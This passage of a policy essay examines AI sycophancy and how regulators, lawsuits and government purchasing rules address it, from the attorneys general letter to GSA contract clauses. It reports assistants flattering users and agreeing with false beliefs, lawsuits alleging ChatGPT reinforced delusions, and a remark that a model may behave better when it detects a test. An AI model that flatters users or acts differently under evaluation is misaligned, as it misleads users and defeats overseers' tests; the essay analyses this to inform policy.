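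Open-ended work of this kind, like advice about a quarrel, is harder to check than code. Sales may have risen because of the campaign, the weather or a competitor's mistake, and no test will fail if the assistant picks the explanation the user most wants to hear. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork, its agent for office tasks, with its ordinary chat assistant, so the same product can now update a spreadsheet and advise on whether the strategy behind it is sensible.

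A buyer can detect some sycophancy without knowing the right answer. For example, an analyst could give the assistant the same sales data twice, saying once that the campaign seems to have worked and once that it seems to have failed. If the conclusion changes, the assistant is responding to the analyst's opinion, not the data. The test costs a few dollars at most, but a manager who likes the first answer has little reason to run it.

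## Rules and public purchasing that reward truthful assistants

A regulator can require accuracy tests that customers rarely run themselves, and a government can refuse to buy an assistant that does badly on them. Such measures help most if customers want accuracy but can't recognise it. If customers prefer flattery, publishing test scores will not change what they buy, and a rule would have to override their choice. Most official measures in force by late 2026 deal with severe harm, especially to children, so they avoid this problem.

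### The attorneys general and OpenAI

On December 9, 2025, a group of US attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories, wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the makers of companion apps such as Replika. The group had 42 members, according to *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. They asked each company to commit to 16 changes by January 16, 2026.

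The attorneys general count overly flattering or agreeable answers as sycophancy. They call an output "delusional" if it is false or likely to mislead, so an invented legal citation would count. But their most demanding requests cover only dangerous outputs. They want companies to test for "potentially harmful" sycophancy before launch, recall a product if they can't stop dangerous outputs, and notify users who have received harmful ones.

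Other requests would also affect how readily assistants agree with users in everyday conversations. Companies would train the people who rate answers to apply a policy on sycophancy, publish statistics on complaints about it, and let outside researchers test models before release and publish the results without needing permission. They would also keep safety decisions separate from efforts to raise revenue, and judge managers on safety as well as growth. The last request is directly relevant to targets like the one OpenAI set in October 2025 for increasing ChatGPT's daily users.

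The attorneys general warn in the letter that companies may already be breaking state laws against defective products and deceptive practices, but the letter creates no new legal duties. Florida then sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). At least four of the eight (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia) had signed the letter. The eight states filed separately but have the same lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

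The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it has protections for young users that many rivals lack, and that it wants rules for the whole industry.

The states' lawsuits against OpenAI rely on consumer protection laws (AsiaOne, 2026, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*). Arizona's attorney general accuses the company of deceiving residents about ChatGPT's safety (*Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). A deception claim depends on both what the company told customers and what the assistant did. If ChatGPT calls a dull novel brilliant, the writer has probably lost nothing that a court would compensate, and OpenAI never promised harsh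 criticism.

A company that advertised its assistant as objective would take a bigger risk, particularly if its own tests had found that answers changed with the user's opinion. That risk could help a company that sells a truth-tracking assistant, because a rival couldn't safely copy its advertising without improving the product. But deception law gives cautious companies a reason to avoid specific promises, as Lumosity's makers might have done if they had expected their claims to cost them money.

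State rules may not last, because in March 2026 the White House proposed a national AI policy that would override state laws if Congress adopted it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sycophantic AI tells users they’re right 49% more than humans do*).

### Companion chatbots

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked mainly how the companies protect children and teenagers, but also how they make money from users' conversations, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*.

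The commission used a power to demand information for a study, so the companies have to answer but don't have to change their products. The question about money could still be valuable, because only the companies know whether their subscribers return to a flattering assistant. Outside researchers can measure whether people say they would. However, answers about teenagers' companions may not apply to adults who want feedback on a business plan.

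California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts those that only handle customer service or help with work. General assistants such as ChatGPT may fall within the definition. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring users at risk to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

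A chatbot can take an adult's side in every quarrel and still comply with the law, provided it handles suicidal users properly and doesn't pass for human. The disclosure rule is also unlikely to weaken flattery's influence, since Cheng and colleagues found that advice labelled as AI affected people's judgement as much as advice they thought a person had written. An earlier version of the bill came closer to addressing flattery by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

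### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation by AI since February 2025. The ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously weaken a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

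An assistant that praises a bad poem is therefore legal, but one that hides evidence of a business's likely failure to persuade a user to put their savings into it might not be. The ban applies to techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, which suggests that a company can't defend itself just by saying it meant no harm. But the Act also describes the techniques as "purposefully" manipulative, so it is unclear whether a court would apply the ban to flattery that a model learned from users' ratings.

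Separate accuracy duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are defined mainly by their purpose, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or deciding who can borrow money. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for such uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

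These duties protect people who have no say in the purchase. A bank chooses its credit software and loses money if the software approves bad loans, but when the software wrongly rejects an applicant, much of the harm falls on the applicant. A conversation with an assistant about a quarrel with a sister will not count as high-risk on either date, so the Act leaves everyday sycophancy mostly to the market.

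### The US government as a buyer

On July 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, according to the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars it from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. David Sacks, one of the order's designers, promised contracts with a "standard of truthfulness", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

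Neither principle mentions agreeing with the user. An assistant would violate the first principle if it confirmed a false claim because an official believed it. That principle also applies to requests for analysis, but it is less clear whether it covers an assistant that calls an official's weak plan excellent.

Agencies judge compliance largely from what vendors tell them. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency can also ask for the model's standing instructions and bias test results, and it can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

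One suggested test uses pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect, such as the party of the politician they mention. The test with the sales data also used pairs, but varied the opinion the user expressed. A tester could ask three models 100 factual questions twice, once as a user who believes the right answer and once as a user who believes a wrong one.

| Model | Right both times | Agrees with the user both times | Wrong or evasive both times |
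|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| Agreeable | 65 | 30 | 5 |
| Evasive | 10 | 0 | 90 |

If 80% of an agency's staff already believe the right answer, the firm model and the agreeable model will both answer correctly 89% of the time, so they would get the same score on an ordinary accuracy test. But staff who start with a wrong belief will get the right answer 85% of the time from the firm model and 65% of the time from the agreeable one. An agency that cared only about neutrality might choose the evasive model, because it never changes its answer to suit the user, even though it is nearly useless.

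The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns the guidance into a contract clause. Contractors must test for bias, including with prompt pairs where feasible, check every year that they still comply, and correct problems at no extra charge. If they miss the deadline for a correction, the department can withhold payment and record the failure in their performance evaluations. But contractors guarantee only that they used reasonable methods to promote factual answers, not that the answers are right.

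The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies, adopted a clause, effective October 19, 2026, that requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a model answers factually. They must also report within seven days any change that makes the model materially less truthful (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can run its own automated tests and suspend a model at any time. The clause applies when a language model is an important feature of the product, and GSA still has to put the clause through formal rulemaking, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

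Penalties under a contract also depend on what the contract is worth. In 2025 xAI agreed to supply its Grok model for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, and OpenAI had a $1 contract that ran until August 2026 (Hickok, 2026, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*). GSA's clause caps a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a failed model at 25% of the order, which would be 25 cents on a $1 order. Companies presumably accept such prices to attract users and win later contracts, so losing that business is probably a bigger threat than the penalty. At these prices, the government is not paying extra for truthfulness.

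### Why critics see political control

The order treats certain ideas as threats to the truth. Its description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are subjects of academic research as well as political slogans. Researchers disagree about how much discrimination explains differences in pay or arrests, and a truthful assistant should describe the evidence on this question. A vendor that wants to keep its contracts might decide it is safer for the assistant to say as little as possible about these subjects.

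GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026) strengthened this concern. It repeated the reference to DEI and allowed the government to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" without disclosing its benchmarks or methods, so a company that failed would have had trouble showing that the test measured political preferences rather than truth.

GSA then removed some provisions that critics disliked. Its June draft dropped the mention of DEI, required written notice before a contractor became liable for removal costs, and obliged the government to explain its reasons (Crowell, 2026, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). That phrase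 has mostly disappeared from the final clause, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements, but the government can still test for unsolicited ideological content and any other factor it chooses.

Some secrecy is necessary, because companies could train their models on any questions they saw beforehand. The government could publish its methods and scoring rules but release the questions only after each test. Outsiders could then check whether the test penalised true statements that officials disliked.

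Hickok, whose organisation has campaigned for stricter rules on buying AI, worries about selective enforcement. A coalition that included her organisation told the budget office that Grok had produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than three million people. If officials excuse one company and punish another for milder faults, vendors will learn to please officials, which is itself a kind of sycophancy. The public record doesn't show whether agencies tested Grok privately.

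Hickok also objects that vendors evaluate themselves and receive users' complaints directly, and that agencies need to revise existing contracts only where practicable. GSA's final clause, which came six months after her article, partly addresses the objection about self-evaluation by allowing the government to run its own tests. If agencies publish the results, a law firm or hospital could consult them before buying the same model.

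### Comparing the instruments

Weak demand for accuracy has several causes, and each instrument deals with a different one.

| Instrument | Market failure it addresses | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Published sycophancy tests | Customers can't tell which assistant is more accurate | Train the model on the test or make it evasive |
| Independent audits | Companies know things about their products that outsiders don't | Choose a lenient auditor or limit what the auditor sees |
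| Liability | Users and other people bear the cost of mistakes | Add disclaimers, settle quietly or refuse useful questions |
| Default settings | People rarely change settings and may regret choosing flattery | Make the candid setting unpleasant and switching easy |
| Subsidies for public-interest tools | Accurate information benefits people who don't pay for it | Present ordinary product development as public-interest work |

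Published tests are the cheapest of the five. An independent body should run them, using fresh questions and the version that the public uses, including its standing instructions. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions during official tests, and an AI model may also behave better when it detects a test. Even a reliable test affects only customers who want a candid assistant, though Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment suggests that many do.

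An auditor can examine what a public test can't, such as whether managers launched a model after their own testers warned that it was too flattering. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who is too strict. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to factories and paid them from a central fund. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors hired by the factories themselves, and the factories they audited polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator could choose the auditor.

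Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent mistakes, but usually a small one. Suppose bad advice costs a user $5,000, one in 50 affected users sues, and half of those who sue win. The company can expect to pay $50 per mistake, so it will not spend $100 to prevent one, even though that would save the user $5,000. Higher damages would increase the incentive, but might also lead the company to refuse medical or legal questions it could have answered well. Insurance can help companies pay large awards if insurers are willing to cover them.

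Damages also matter little to a company that can't pay them. The chatbot company Character.AI, whose owner received the December letter, has since gone bankrupt, according to a notice from the law firm Crowell. Public enforcement doesn't depend on users deciding to sue. New York's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, though its main task is to enforce the state's AI safety laws, not to police flattery.

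A rule could require assistants, by default, to give the best argument against a user's plan before endorsing it. Users could turn this off, but most probably wouldn't, judging by how many subscribers keep paying out of inertia. The rule would have to cover every major assistant, or users who disliked the default could move to a competitor. Companies could also undermine it by asking new users if they want a "friendlier" assistant, much as websites design cookie notices to get people to click "accept".

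Subsidies suit work that anyone can copy or use for free, such as fact-checks and test questions. Meta's withdrawal from fact-checking in the United States shows the risk of relying on a funder whose interests may change. A government that funds fact-checkers might also expect favourable treatment. Fixed multi-year grants from an independent panel would reduce both risks. Funders should also be wary of judging projects by audience size, because a project can attract users by telling them what they want to hear.

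### Free speech, choice and competition

American courts have not settled how far the constitution protects chatbots' output as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing a case about the suicide of a 14-year-old Character.AI user declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if other courts agree, users have an interest in hearing political opinions, and a law that barred chatbots from agreeing with users would invite abuse. A duty to publish test results is easier to defend because it does not restrict what the assistant can say. A company could still object if the law made it display a score it considered misleading.

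The government has more freedom to decide what it buys than what companies may sell to the public, and Trump's order recommends caution about regulating models in the private market. But a company that changes its model to win a federal contract may sell the same version to everyone. A government's purchasing rules could then influence what millions of private users read.

Some people know that an assistant flatters them and enjoy it, and a regulator seems to have little reason to stop them. Belief utility is a real benefit, and someone who wants encouragement with a hobby may lose nothing by getting it. This argument is weaker for users who mistake agreement for objectivity, because they haven't knowingly chosen comfort over accuracy. It also doesn't address harm to other people, such as a partner who never receives a deserved apology. Concern about paternalism is therefore a good reason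 to let users turn off a candid default, but not to oppose tests that would help users understand what they are using.

Deciding who defines truth is harder, as the dispute over DEI shows. Testers can avoid part of this problem by using prompt pairs. For example, they can ask about immigration once as a conservative and once as a liberal, then check whether the assistant reports the same evidence to both, without deciding which policy is right. An assistant that gives everyone the same falsehood would pass this test, so testers also need factual questions. They could limit these to matters with well-established answers, such as official election results or the dose of a common drug, and use only prompt pairs for disputed questions.

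Competition may already be correcting the worst flattery. OpenAI quickly withdrew its April 2025 update. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy did not attract users and that assistants had not become more one-sided. Business customers can also run their own tests. A strict law might entrench large companies that can afford to comply and leave users with fewer alternatives.

But every assistant in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey still favoured the user's side, so competition seems to have discouraged absurd praise without removing subtler agreement. Running the same test on every assistant every six months would show whether this bias is changing. Regulators would have little reason to do more if candid assistants scored well and then gained customers. The case for audits and candid defaults would be stronger if scores stayed low or customers ignored them.
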